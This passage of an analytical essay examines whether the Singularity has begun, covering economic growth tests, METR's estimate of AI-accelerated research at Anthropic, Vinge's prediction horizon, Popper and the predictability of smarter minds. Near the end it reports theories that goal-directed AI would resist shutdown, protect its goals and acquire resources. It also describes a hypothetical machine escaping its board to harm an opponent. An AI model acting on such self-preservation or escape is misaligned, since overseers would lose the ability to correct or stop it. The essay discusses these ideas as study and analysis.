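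Nordhaus looked first at what consumers buy. If they spent a growing share of their income on the goods whose prices fall fastest, the economy would shift towards its most rapidly improving industries. He checked 89 categories of spending, with data going back to 1929, and found a slight shift in the opposite direction. This shift slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1% a year.

He then applied six tests to production in the United States:

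| What should happen as the Singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Elasticity of about 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Owners of capital get a rising share of income | Their share rose by nearly half a percentage point a year from 2000 | Positive |
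| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Capital fell slowly relative to output from 1960 | Negative |
| Computers, software and similar assets become a larger part of all capital | Their share rose | Positive |
| If official figures miss gains from computing, those gains appear in other industries | No broad rise in productivity there | Negative |

Even the two positive tests put the Singularity about a century away. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. If capital's share kept rising at its recent rate, it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take twenty years.

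The negative tests are good evidence that an economic explosion had not begun by 2014. Nordhaus's projected dates are much less reliable, because he got them by extending past trends at a constant rate, and in an explosion the rate changes. In the hyperbolic example above, the growth rate rises from 2% to 4% in the first 25 years. Extending that trend in a straight line would put 20% growth in year 225, but it comes in year 45.

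The data also end before the present generation of AI, and Nordhaus published the final version of the article in 2021. Researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab now apply similar tests to newer figures on their page *Tracking the economic singularity*, looking for a transformation at least as important as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. On 1 July 2026 they saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". In an earlier version of the page, the lab warned that positive readings would not necessarily prove that explosive growth was coming.

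David Roodman took a simpler approach in 2020. He fitted a curve to the long history of world output, allowing for random shocks, and left out most of the theory about what causes growth. Like von Foerster's curve, Roodman's reaches infinity in a finite time. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion comparing his work with Nordhaus's, one participant objected that periods of fast or slow acceleration tend to persist. Output has accelerated little for about forty years, so the participant would add at least 20 to 40 years to Roodman's date. Past output growth may also have depended on population growth, which is slowing. If so, Roodman's curve could fail for the same reason as von Foerster's.

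But nobody in that discussion showed that Nordhaus's method was better. One commenter pointed out that Nordhaus uses a fairly small amount of recent data and makes strong assumptions about how technology affects the economy. Roodman needs fewer assumptions of that kind, but his fit can't show whether the things that caused growth in the past still do. The two disagree mostly because Roodman gives more weight to thousands of years of accelerating growth, while Nordhaus gives more weight to several decades in which growth didn't accelerate.

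### Can self-improvement last?

Other definitions refer to growth in machine intelligence instead of output. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful quantity and that machines may reach the human level. He argues that their intelligence is unlikely to keep growing after that for long enough to produce a singularity.

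Even exponential growth may be too slow for an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If intelligence doubled every two years, the same growth would take twenty years. Most people who model an explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad thinks such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that a few suggestive arguments aren't enough.

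His main argument, which Hanson also made in 1998, is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first and never replaced. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because firms put far more people and money into the work. By 2014, each unit of research achieved about an eighteenth as much as it had in 1971.

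Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not end the shortage of easy discoveries, because the shortage comes from the problems themselves. He grants that a machine might cope better with the huge amount a modern scientist has to learn. But if progress requires many rounds of self-improvement, even a small loss in each round adds up.

The best reply is that the number of researchers would grow too. In Alexander's repaired loop, success pays for more machines, and better machines do more research. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty of research grows faster than the supply of it.

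Suppose that machines do all the research, that each doubling of their ability doubles the research they do in a month, and that the first doubling takes a year. If the second doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the first, it takes nine months. If the third needs 1.5 times as much as the second, it takes less than seven. Progress speeds up even though ideas are getting harder to find. If each doubling instead needs 2.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress slows down. Progress speeds up only if this factor is below 2.

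Computer chips fall well on the fast side of that line. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the research needed for each doubling grew eighteenfold, or roughly 15% per doubling. If each doubling of transistors had also doubled the amount of research being done, each doubling would have taken less time than the last.

The reply shows that diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion. As Thorstad acknowledges, many models that predict one, including Roodman's, already allow for them. But this is still far from proof that an explosion will happen. Making chips requires factories and experiments as well as thought, and these may not speed up with the researchers. Thorstad gives a similar example from computing. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program without limit but can't speed up the rest, the program can become at most ten times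 faster. Diminishing returns may also become steeper as the easy improvements run out.

### The evidence in late 2026

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the Singularity was under way. The Stanford researchers, who updated their results the same month, saw no decisive sign of an economic transformation. The two positions conflict only if Altman meant an economic Singularity.

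The strongest evidence for him concerns the speed of AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent a small team to the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. The team examined internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear standard of success, about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

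The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the lower figure. Either Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less specialized for tests than those of its competitors.

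METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI. AI's share matters more than the doubling because AI that speeds up the building of better AI is the feedback loop in Good's argument. According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, and it stated which important evidence was missing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, METR agreed that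 the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

The acceleration also appears outside one company's private data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, by how well each predicted data the researchers had held back. Three of the four measures of AI ability showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. A new method of this kind could raise the pace once without starting a loop. To tell the difference, researchers would need to see whether the pace keeps rising after the method has spread.

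The units for measuring intelligence, unlike those for counting people or dollars, are also partly arbitrary. Suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly in one year, 99% in the next and 99.9% in the year after. Its progress is slowing sharply if we count correct answers, but steady if we count mistakes, which fall tenfold each year. On a third scale, the same results could look like an explosion. So "twice as fast" means twice as fast on a particular index, and an acceleration is more convincing when it appears on several scales chosen beforehand.

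The tests are also becoming less reliable as models improve. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a human expert. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If an intelligence explosion began now, its early stages might therefore be hard to detect.

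The economic figures are much less dramatic. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that building data centres, the large computing facilities on which AI runs, had raised US output by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The effect is small because about three-quarters of the extra investment was spent on imports. Including the consumer spending encouraged by the accompanying rise in the stock market brings the estimate to about 0.6%.

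That 0.3% is the total added to the level of output over about two years, not an addition to each year's growth. Furman's estimate covers spending on building AI but not what AI helps people produce, so it is weak evidence about whether AI could cause an economic explosion. It does show that the enormous sums going into data centres are not an explosion in themselves. Furman sees some signs of higher productivity from AI but calls them "debatable and not large".

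Economists disagree about whether AI has begun to raise productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimates that US productivity grew by roughly 2.7% in 2025, almost twice the average of the past decade (Fortune, 2026). He believes earlier investments in AI are starting to raise productivity, but he wants to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on overall productivity still appeared small. They think the recent improvement probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI, which produces text, pictures and code.

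Even if Brynjolfsson is right, growth of 2.7% is far from Nordhaus's threshold of 20%. Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that US economic growth has stayed at about 2% a year for 150 years, despite electricity, cars and computers. The owner of a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times more productive. Jones thinks AI could well raise the growth rate, but that the tasks it does badly will delay this. So machines could improve very quickly for years before the effect on total output became obvious.

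### Vinge's symptoms

In his 1998 replies to Hanson's panel, Vinge suggested comparing real events with several scenarios, which doesn't require an index or a growth model. In one scenario, the Singularity never comes. Software gets only slightly better however fast the hardware improves, large computer projects keep failing because nobody can manage their complexity, and in 2050 experts explain why machine intelligence was obviously impossible.

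Vinge thought that the way engineers built software would indicate how likely the Singularity was. If they went on designing large systems with every step fixed in advance, he would expect failures. If they turned to methods that resembled biology, and accepted behaviour they couldn't predict exactly, the Singularity was more likely. He guessed that in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems by comparing them to animals.

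This symptom has appeared, though a little later than he guessed. Engineers build a modern AI model by training a large network of simple units, loosely inspired by nerve cells, on huge numbers of examples, rather than by writing out its behaviour line by line. They then test it to find out what it can do. But this is evidence only that one obstacle has gone. A world full of trained networks could still have ordinary economic growth and no superintelligence.

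His second symptom was that the most effective research organizations would no longer have crippling shortages of scientists, engineers and other skilled people. METR's estimate is some evidence of this. If AI is responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, it is already doing work that would otherwise have needed more researchers. But the estimate covers one company and mostly well-specified tasks, and it doesn't show that Anthropic or any other laboratory has stopped needing skilled people.

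The third was lasting technological unemployment. Vinge meant a permanent fall in the demand for human work, not workers moving from one industry to another, which has happened many times. There is no clear sign of this. In an analysis mostly completed in June 2026, Carollo and colleagues found that the effects of AI on US jobs appeared small and somewhat mixed. Some studies find larger effects on young workers in particular occupations, but those are not yet a permanent fall in overall demand for human work.

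Of the three, unemployment would be the most useful to an ordinary person making plans, but it is also likely to appear last. Firms need time to reorganize around new machines, and people lose jobs for many reasons unrelated to AI. Someone who waits for clear national unemployment statistics may have very little time to prepare. The speed of AI research gives an earlier but less certain warning, because faster research may not lead to widespread job losses.

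Altman and his critics could agree on every one of these figures and still disagree about whether the Singularity has begun:

| Meaning of "Singularity" | What to measure | Reading in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output that reaches infinity on a definite date (Type II) | Whether each doubling of output takes less time than the last | No sign of it |
| Economic growth that speeds up without limit (Type I) | Whether the growth rate keeps rising | Not established; US productivity growth rose in 2025, but economists dispute the cause |
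| Very fast economic growth | Whether growth passes 20% a year | No |
| Faster progress in AI | Yearly gains on tests | Yes, on well-specified tasks |
| Intelligence explosion | Whether AI speeds up AI research, and whether each gain leads to further gains | Probably yes to the first; too early to say for the second |
| Creation of superintelligence | Whether machines far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work | Not shown; the main tests cover a narrower range of work |
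| Vinge's symptoms of 1998 | Software that resembles biology, no shortage of researchers, lasting unemployment | The first is present, the second is uncertain and the third is absent |

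## Does it make sense to define it as the point where prediction fails?

If the Singularity means the point where prediction fails, figures on output and AI research can't show whether it has begun. That meaning comes mainly from Vinge. In *Singular Visionary*, a *Wired* interview, Kelly (1995) asked him what a singularity meant for human culture. Vinge replied that his idea was very narrow. He said that if people ever made machines as smart as humans, they or their machines would soon make smarter ones, and the human era would be over. He then explained the name with a remark about things being "completely unknowable." The name therefore refers to human ignorance, which doesn't follow from his forecast about machines without further argument.

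### From goldfish to an opaque wall

The argument has three premises, though Vinge mostly leaves the last one unstated:

1. After the Singularity, minds smarter than human ones will drive progress.
2. People will understand those minds no better than goldfish understand people.
3. Anyone who cannot understand a mind cannot predict what it will bring about.

If all three are true, nobody alive today can predict life after the Singularity. Vinge wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers had been the first to feel this "opaque wall across the future". When they tried to work out everything technology might do, they had once reached the unknowable only millions of years ahead, but now they reached it in the near future. Even interplanetary empires seemed to belong to the posthuman era.

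The trouble writers have imagining life after the Singularity is weak evidence that prediction fails there. A novelist needs characters, conversations and thousands of small details that fit together, but someone with a pension needs to know only a few things, such as whether money will still buy food.

The premise that smarter minds will drive progress may apply to less of life than it seems to. Benford, one of the science-fiction writers on Hanson's 1998 panel, expected most of humanity to take no part in a Singularity and barely to notice it. If Nielsen was right that superintelligent machines might not compete with people, parts of human life would stay as predictable as before. The future of village football might be no harder to foresee than it is now, even if the future of physics became impossible to foresee. In his replies to the panel, Vinge agreed that superhuman minds might prefer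 to live elsewhere, perhaps on the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. But he warned that second-rate and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck among people.

Hanson attacked the comparison with goldfish. He doubted that every creature finds much more intelligent creatures incomprehensible. Goldfish fail to understand people, he argued, because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans have a general language that lets them make claims about almost anything, including other minds. Even a very stupid computer program can take in most things if people explain them in enough detail. Understanding a new kind of mind might require new concepts, but Hanson saw little reason to think that people could not develop them or learn them from someone else. Researchers had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. Groups of people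 also understand things that no single member does.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. But Hanson's reply has a gap, because people may be able to understand something in principle but not in time to use it. Reading an explanation with a billion steps would take nearly 32 years at one step a second, without sleep. Hanson gives good reasons to think that we could eventually understand greater minds, but no good reason to think that anyone could follow one while it worked.

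Hanson also accepted that new kinds of minds might make the future somewhat harder to see, but he denied that there was a sharp edge beyond which we can see nothing. In his view, our vision fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual". The difference matters to anyone making plans, because if our vision fades gradually, we can still foresee broad developments after the details become unclear, whereas a sharp edge would hide both.

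The remaining, unstated premise is that people cannot predict what they do not understand. Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the discussion on the Extropians list, tested this premise by considering insects. They probably have no understanding at all, but their instincts contain a rough model of the world. A butterfly finds flowers and avoids large animals, including people, which is useful because some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans. They deal successfully with the parts of human behaviour that matter to them and know nothing about the rest. Finney thought that people might similarly draw some simple conclusions about posthuman minds.

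Finney's example is a good answer to the claim that weaker minds can predict nothing about stronger ones, but it offers limited reassurance. Butterflies evolved their instincts about large animals over millions of years, as those that reacted wrongly died. People have had no such practice with superhuman minds. The instinct that helps a butterfly escape a child's net also fails in some of the cases that matter most, such as when a farmer ploughs up its meadow.

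Much of this dispute depends on what counts as a prediction. For Nielsen, a future is predictable to some degree whenever we have reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. By that standard, even excluding some possibilities is useful, and Nielsen expected the laws of physics to exclude several. He was much less sure that anyone could foresee how political and economic institutions would develop, since forecasts of these are already poor.

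Complete ignorance is hard even to state in Nielsen's terms. Suppose someone claims to know nothing about who will own land in 2100, and so gives every possible answer the same probability. If the answers are "people" and "not people", the probability of "people" is 50%. If "not people" is split into governments, machines and nobody, it falls to 25%. The person has learned nothing between the two calculations, so the probability depends on which outcomes they chose to list.

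### If nobody could know anything

Bostrom pointed out that unpredictability is a very strong claim. It means that nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, not just that people know little about it now. If we were convinced of this, he argued, we would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because we could not tell which actions would help.

The claim could still be true, since a true claim can be discouraging. But this shows that few people act as if they believe it, and Vinge did not. He wrote in 1993 that people were free to set the initial conditions and make the outcome less harmful, although, as with starting an avalanche, the right nudge might not be clear. In 1998 he said that if the takeoff was soft, speculating about superhumans was "a matter of life and death".

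Vinge speculated a good deal himself. When Kelly offered him an imaginary return trip to any time, he chose fifty years into the future because he might come back with profitable information. A goldfish that spent a day in an office would learn nothing it could use. Vinge's choice doesn't strictly contradict his view, since he would at least have found out whether the Singularity had happened, but he plainly expected to make some sense of what he saw.

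Vinge ended his 1998 replies with an essay he had written for a British science-fiction convention in 1996. He offered it to the panel, with a joke at his own expense, as one "possible flavor of unknowability". The essay calls the posthuman era "beyond human knowing" in one sense, since its main inhabitants would be like gods compared with us, but then describes it. He imagines a worldwide network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, which keep merging and separating. They compete, but the losers survive and go on contributing. He based this on bacteria, which pass genes between very different types, and on companies, whose knowledge can outlive their failure.

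Bostrom made bolder predictions. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also expected its makers' values to shape the result, which would limit the number of likely futures. Vinge had suggested to Kelly that we see no alien civilizations because they have become too weird for us to interact with. Bostrom disagreed, because a civilization that spread so fast would be hard to miss. Both men were making claims about what happens after a Singularity, though neither could check them.

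Sandberg worried more about the idea's effect on discussion. He said many conversations about the "Transcension", in which people become something completely unknowable, ended with the remark that nobody could predict anything, just as a religious believer might end one with the will of God. He also said the idea made people feel helpless. Hanson made the same complaint about Vinge's word "unknowable", which he called a mental block. Some of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people for trying to analyse the world after the Singularity, and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Vinge did not do so in his reply, but he defended such speculation as enjoyable and, in a soft takeoff, vital.

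### Whose horizon?

Defining the Singularity as a prediction horizon requires an observer. Chislenko, another member of the panel, noted that every prediction involves someone estimating particular quantities for a certain time ahead. He thought most people had already reached their Singularity because they had never tried to understand the trends that shape civilization. In his view, a future with more and smarter machines would look about as confusing to them as the present does. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer, many possible points of entry and a position that keeps moving.

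How far ahead people can predict depends on what they are predicting. Astronomers can date eclipses centuries ahead, but weather forecasts lose most of their detail after about two weeks. Defining the Singularity as the point where prediction fails therefore leaves unclear which predictions must fail.

The weather forecaster's horizon also moves forward by a day each day. Because it always stays two weeks ahead, no one ever reaches it, so it can't mark a turning point in history. Vinge's wall would have to stand at a fixed date. If that date were 2045, forecasters in 2035 could see at most ten years ahead, and those in 2044 only one. People could check that claim as the date approached, provided they first agreed on what the forecasters were trying to predict.

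Even if the point where prediction fails is fixed, it might not be the same for everyone. In the 2008 interview that Orban published, Vinge said he was more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people, but he allowed that the point might be moot if people became smarter on the way there. Suppose a woman has her intelligence enhanced every year and her neighbour refuses enhancement. She can follow each year's changes fairly easily, but he soon finds them baffling. By this definition, the Singularity has happened for him but not for her.

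### Vinge's milder claim

Vinge ended up defending only the claim that progress would become harder to understand than before, but he still leaned intuitively toward the stronger claim that superhuman minds are unknowable.

He also described a kind of superhuman that people could imagine fairly well. Its self-aware part might be no cleverer than a person, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition because it would unconsciously combine vast amounts of information. Human minds already do this on a smaller scale. People can recognize a friend's walk from across a street without knowing how, and this doesn't usually make them incomprehensible to us.

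Vinge's explanation of the "wall" is milder than the word suggests. He compared it to a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary, and people can look for one. For example, the rule for how water expands as it heats stops working when the water boils, but engineers can still calculate what the steam will do.

In the follow-up post where he accepted Vinge's milder wording, Hanson moved the argument to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that if our descendants kept improving their technology for a billion years, we would find their world very hard to imagine. To Hanson, Vinge's view was radical because he expected superhuman machines within a few decades and a world almost that strange a few years later. If Hanson is right, the Singularity is set apart by its speed rather than by the difficulty of prediction, which applies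 to any sufficiently distant future.

Vinge went on using both versions. In the outline of his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he wrote that what follows the Singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier technological advances. In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Brand summarized another of Vinge's talks and described what follows the transformation as unknowable. The milder version is much easier to believe but makes a poor definition, because "less knowable" is a matter of degree. Most new technologies make the future a little harder to foresee, and Vinge did not say how much harder it would have to become to count as a Singularity.

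### What Popper's argument rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper had a reason for thinking that people cannot foresee history that does not depend on superhuman minds. He argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history. The naimisha_forest blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the preface at length.

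The argument depends mostly on the claim about scientific knowledge, which Popper defended briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". As naimisha_forest explains, if someone in 1957 had known clearly what the internet would be and how it would work, the discovery would already have been part of what was known in 1957.

This rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but people can still predict quite a lot else about it. A drug company that tests a thousand compounds may expect about ten to work without knowing which. People can also describe an invention by what it would do, as Good did in 1965 when he defined an ultraintelligent machine without knowing how to build one. Popper himself wrote that his argument refuted the prediction of developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge might influence them. Sandberg (2021), in *Popper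 vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, discussed where the critique still goes too far.

Popper said that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. This limit applied in 1957 just as it does now, and it would apply to a superintelligence too, so it gives no reason to expect prediction to start failing at any particular date. If the limit were enough to make a Singularity, there would have been one for as long as people have been learning things.

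Superintelligence could change the pace of discovery. If machines made a century's worth of discoveries in ten years, then for anything that depends on discoveries, forecasting ten years ahead would be roughly as hard as forecasting a century ahead is now. Someone who could once forecast twenty years ahead could forecast only two. This is a better reason than the goldfish comparison to expect forecasts to reach less far, because it holds even if people can understand every discovery once it is made. It applies only to things that depend on discoveries, so eclipses would be no harder to predict.

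Conditional forecasts also remain possible. Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, distinguishes them from prophecies, which state unconditionally what will happen in history. For example, a physicist can say that a boiler will explode under certain conditions, and an economist can say that a black market will develop if goods are scarce, the government controls prices and there is no effective punishment. Either statement becomes a plain forecast only when one adds that its conditions hold.

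If superintelligent police could detect every illegal sale, no black market would develop. This wouldn't disprove the economist's statement, because one of its conditions would not be met. A person planning for such a world could still use the statement if they checked its conditions first. Bostrom made a similar point about incentives. He expected ordinary economic reasoning to predict some of what independent superintelligences would do if several of them competed with one another.

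Constraints also remain. According to Knowt's study notes *Popper 1944*, Popper observed that every natural law amounts to a statement that something cannot happen, for example, that one cannot carry water in a sieve or build a perpetual motion machine. A statement like this can be useful even to someone who doesn't know what will be invented. A later discovery might show that a supposed law was wrong, but the fact that superhuman minds will make discoveries is not evidence against any particular law.

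### Three kinds of ignorance

"Unknowable" can mean that people don't know what will happen, that they don't understand it, or that they can't imagine what it would be like to live through it. Each of these can occur without the others. Physicists understand the physics of a roulette wheel well, but nobody in the casino knows where the ball will land. A dog may expect its owner home at six without knowing what an office is. A doctor who has never given birth can predict and explain the stages of labour without knowing how it feels.

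Vinge's goldfish argument assumes that nobody can predict what they don't understand, which is false as a general rule. A goldfish can't understand the people in the room, but it can learn to expect food when someone walks up to the tank.

Vinge's worry still has some merit, because predictions made without understanding break easily. The dog will be wrong, without warning, on the day its owner changes jobs. People living among superhuman minds might likewise rely on a regularity, such as a monthly payment from a machine-run economy, without being able to tell when it was about to end.

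Bostrom argued that people might usefully predict many aspects of how posthumans behave and think, even without understanding them in other ways. Suppose we knew that future minds would fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible. We might not be able to work out which physical structures would produce the most pleasure, and we would have no idea what such extreme bliss felt like. Bostrom granted that, in that sense, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

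Vinge had this problem with his own hopes too. He told Kelly he dreamed of being much smarter and living forever. But a mind of ordinary human size that lived for 10,000 years would be like a repeating tape loop, so it would have to grow. He compared a person to a thimbleful of dark blue dye, which turns a bathtub of water quite blue, leaves a trace when poured from there into a swimming pool, and ends up like a thimbleful in the Atlantic. Someone offered such a life might be certain that the treatment worked, and understand exactly how, without knowing what the later person would be like or whether it would still be them. A better forecast would not help them decide whether to accept.

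## What can be known about a mind smarter than one's own?

People who play chess against a strong computer can foresee the result without understanding how it comes about. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Its engineers couldn't have predicted its next move, but they could predict with some confidence that it would beat an ordinary player.

### Vinge's principle

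They couldn't predict its moves for a reason now named after Vinge. According to *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play.

In Yudkowsky's Deep Blue example, a club chess player who could always predict the machine's moves could make those moves herself, and so play at least as well as it does. No club player can play that well, so none can always predict its moves.

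A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could find Deep Blue's move by working through all its calculations on paper. That is true in theory, but Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, and a person who examined one a minute would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its work. The principle therefore applies to people who have limited time and no machine to help them. People living among superintelligent machines might be able to ask one machine what another will do, though they would have to trust the answer.

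### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned this reasoning into a short proof by contradiction. He argues that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

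The proof shows only that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, or enough of them to match the machine. Some decisions may still be predictable. For example, a superintelligence asked for the sum of two and two will presumably answer four. Yampolskiy claims only that people cannot predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and accepts that statistical forecasts could still do better than chance.

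In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) later classed the proof as less than rigorous because it depends on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence. They also noted that the proof doesn't rule out imperfect predictions that are good enough to use, and asked how much predictability would be enough.

Another weak step in the proof is the assumption that anyone who can predict decisions can also work them out. A passenger with a railway timetable can predict thousands of departures without being able to draw up the timetable. Similarly, if a superintelligence published its plans and kept to them, people could predict its decisions by reading the plans.

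The principle is also weaker in games simple enough to solve. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that even a machine that plays noughts and crosses perfectly can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies. The human may not foresee every move, since several are often equally good, but none of them can make the human lose. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only if the machine can't affect anything beyond the board. If it could turn some of its circuits into a radio and reach the internet, it might pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

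Most situations in life resemble the bystander example more than the board example. A smarter agent may also know facts that other people don't, and those people may then be unable to recognize a good plan even when they see it. In Yudkowsky's example, someone in the eleventh century who saw a sketch of an air conditioner would not realize that it could cool a house, though they would easily have understood the promise of a cool house in August.

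### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A thought experiment helps show how someone can be sure of a result without knowing the steps that lead to it. White has 20 legal first moves in chess. Suppose an observer who knows little about chess gives each a 5% chance of being Deep Blue's choice. A second player, RandomBlue, picks each of its moves at random, using the probabilities the observer assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves.

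The observer gives each option for the next move a 5% chance with either player, but should expect very different results. Against a good club player, Deep Blue would almost certainly win, while RandomBlue would soon start losing pieces for nothing.

Even with better forecasts, RandomBlue would probably make a serious mistake during a game. Suppose a strong player supplies forecasts good enough that only one in twenty of RandomBlue's moves is a serious mistake. If the mistakes are independent, its chance of getting through a 40-move game without one is 0.95^40, or about 13%.

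A surprising move has a different likely explanation depending on which player makes it. If Deep Blue appears to give away its queen, the observer should suspect a trap, because Deep Blue compared that move with the alternatives and rated it highest. If RandomBlue does the same, it was probably bad luck in the draw. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out Deep Blue's move and give it a probability of 100%, and RandomBlue would then play exactly like Deep Blue.

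Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of a smarter agent's individual moves but confident of their result. In an everyday example from his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. His confidence depends on knowing that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. One reader compared the friend to a thermostat set to 20°C. Anyone can predict the room's temperature, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

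In chess, the Elo rating system puts a number on this confidence. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With equal ratings, the expected score is 0.5. An advantage of 200 points raises it to 0.76 and one of 400 points to 0.91. At 800 points the formula becomes 1/1.01, or about 0.99, so the stronger player should score about 99 points in 100 games. A spectator can work this out without knowing how the pieces move.

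### Away from the chessboard

Elo ratings summarize games that people and programs have already played, and nobody has a similar record for superintelligence. Forecasting a chess result also depends on knowing the goal, on skill deciding the outcome, and on there being no equally strong opponent.

The rules of chess fix the goal, but if Deep Blue's programmers had told it to lose, its skill would have made defeat more certain. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) suggests two ways people might know a real superintelligence's goal. Its designers might succeed in giving it the goal they chose, or engineers might create it by copying a human brain, in which case it might keep that person's motives. He warns that the copying, or later improvements, could easily corrupt those motives.

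Even if we know a smarter mind's goal, we can predict only the outcomes that the goal is about. Someone in the eleventh century who knew that air conditioning was meant to cool houses could have predicted cool houses, but not electricity bills or the refrigerants that later damaged the ozone layer.

Skill matters less when the outcome depends on chance. A superintelligence that buys one ticket in a fair lottery has the same chance of winning as anyone else, and chaotic systems such as the weather limit how far ahead any mind can steer events.

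We can be much less confident that a strong player will win when its opponent is equally strong. If Deep Blue plays an identical copy of itself, its expected score is 0.5, however well it plays. Brcic and Yampolskiy also cite a proof that perfectly rational players can be impossible to predict when they are unsure of each other's payoffs. Each player's best decision depends on what the opponent does, which in turn depends on the player's own decisions. Stronger assumptions about the game can make the players predictable.

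### Means that serve most goals

People who don't know a machine's goal may still be able to guess some of the means it will use. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals call for the same means, such as energy and self-preservation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell on self-preservation: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any efficient goal-directed system would try to improve itself, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, even if nobody programmed these aims into it.

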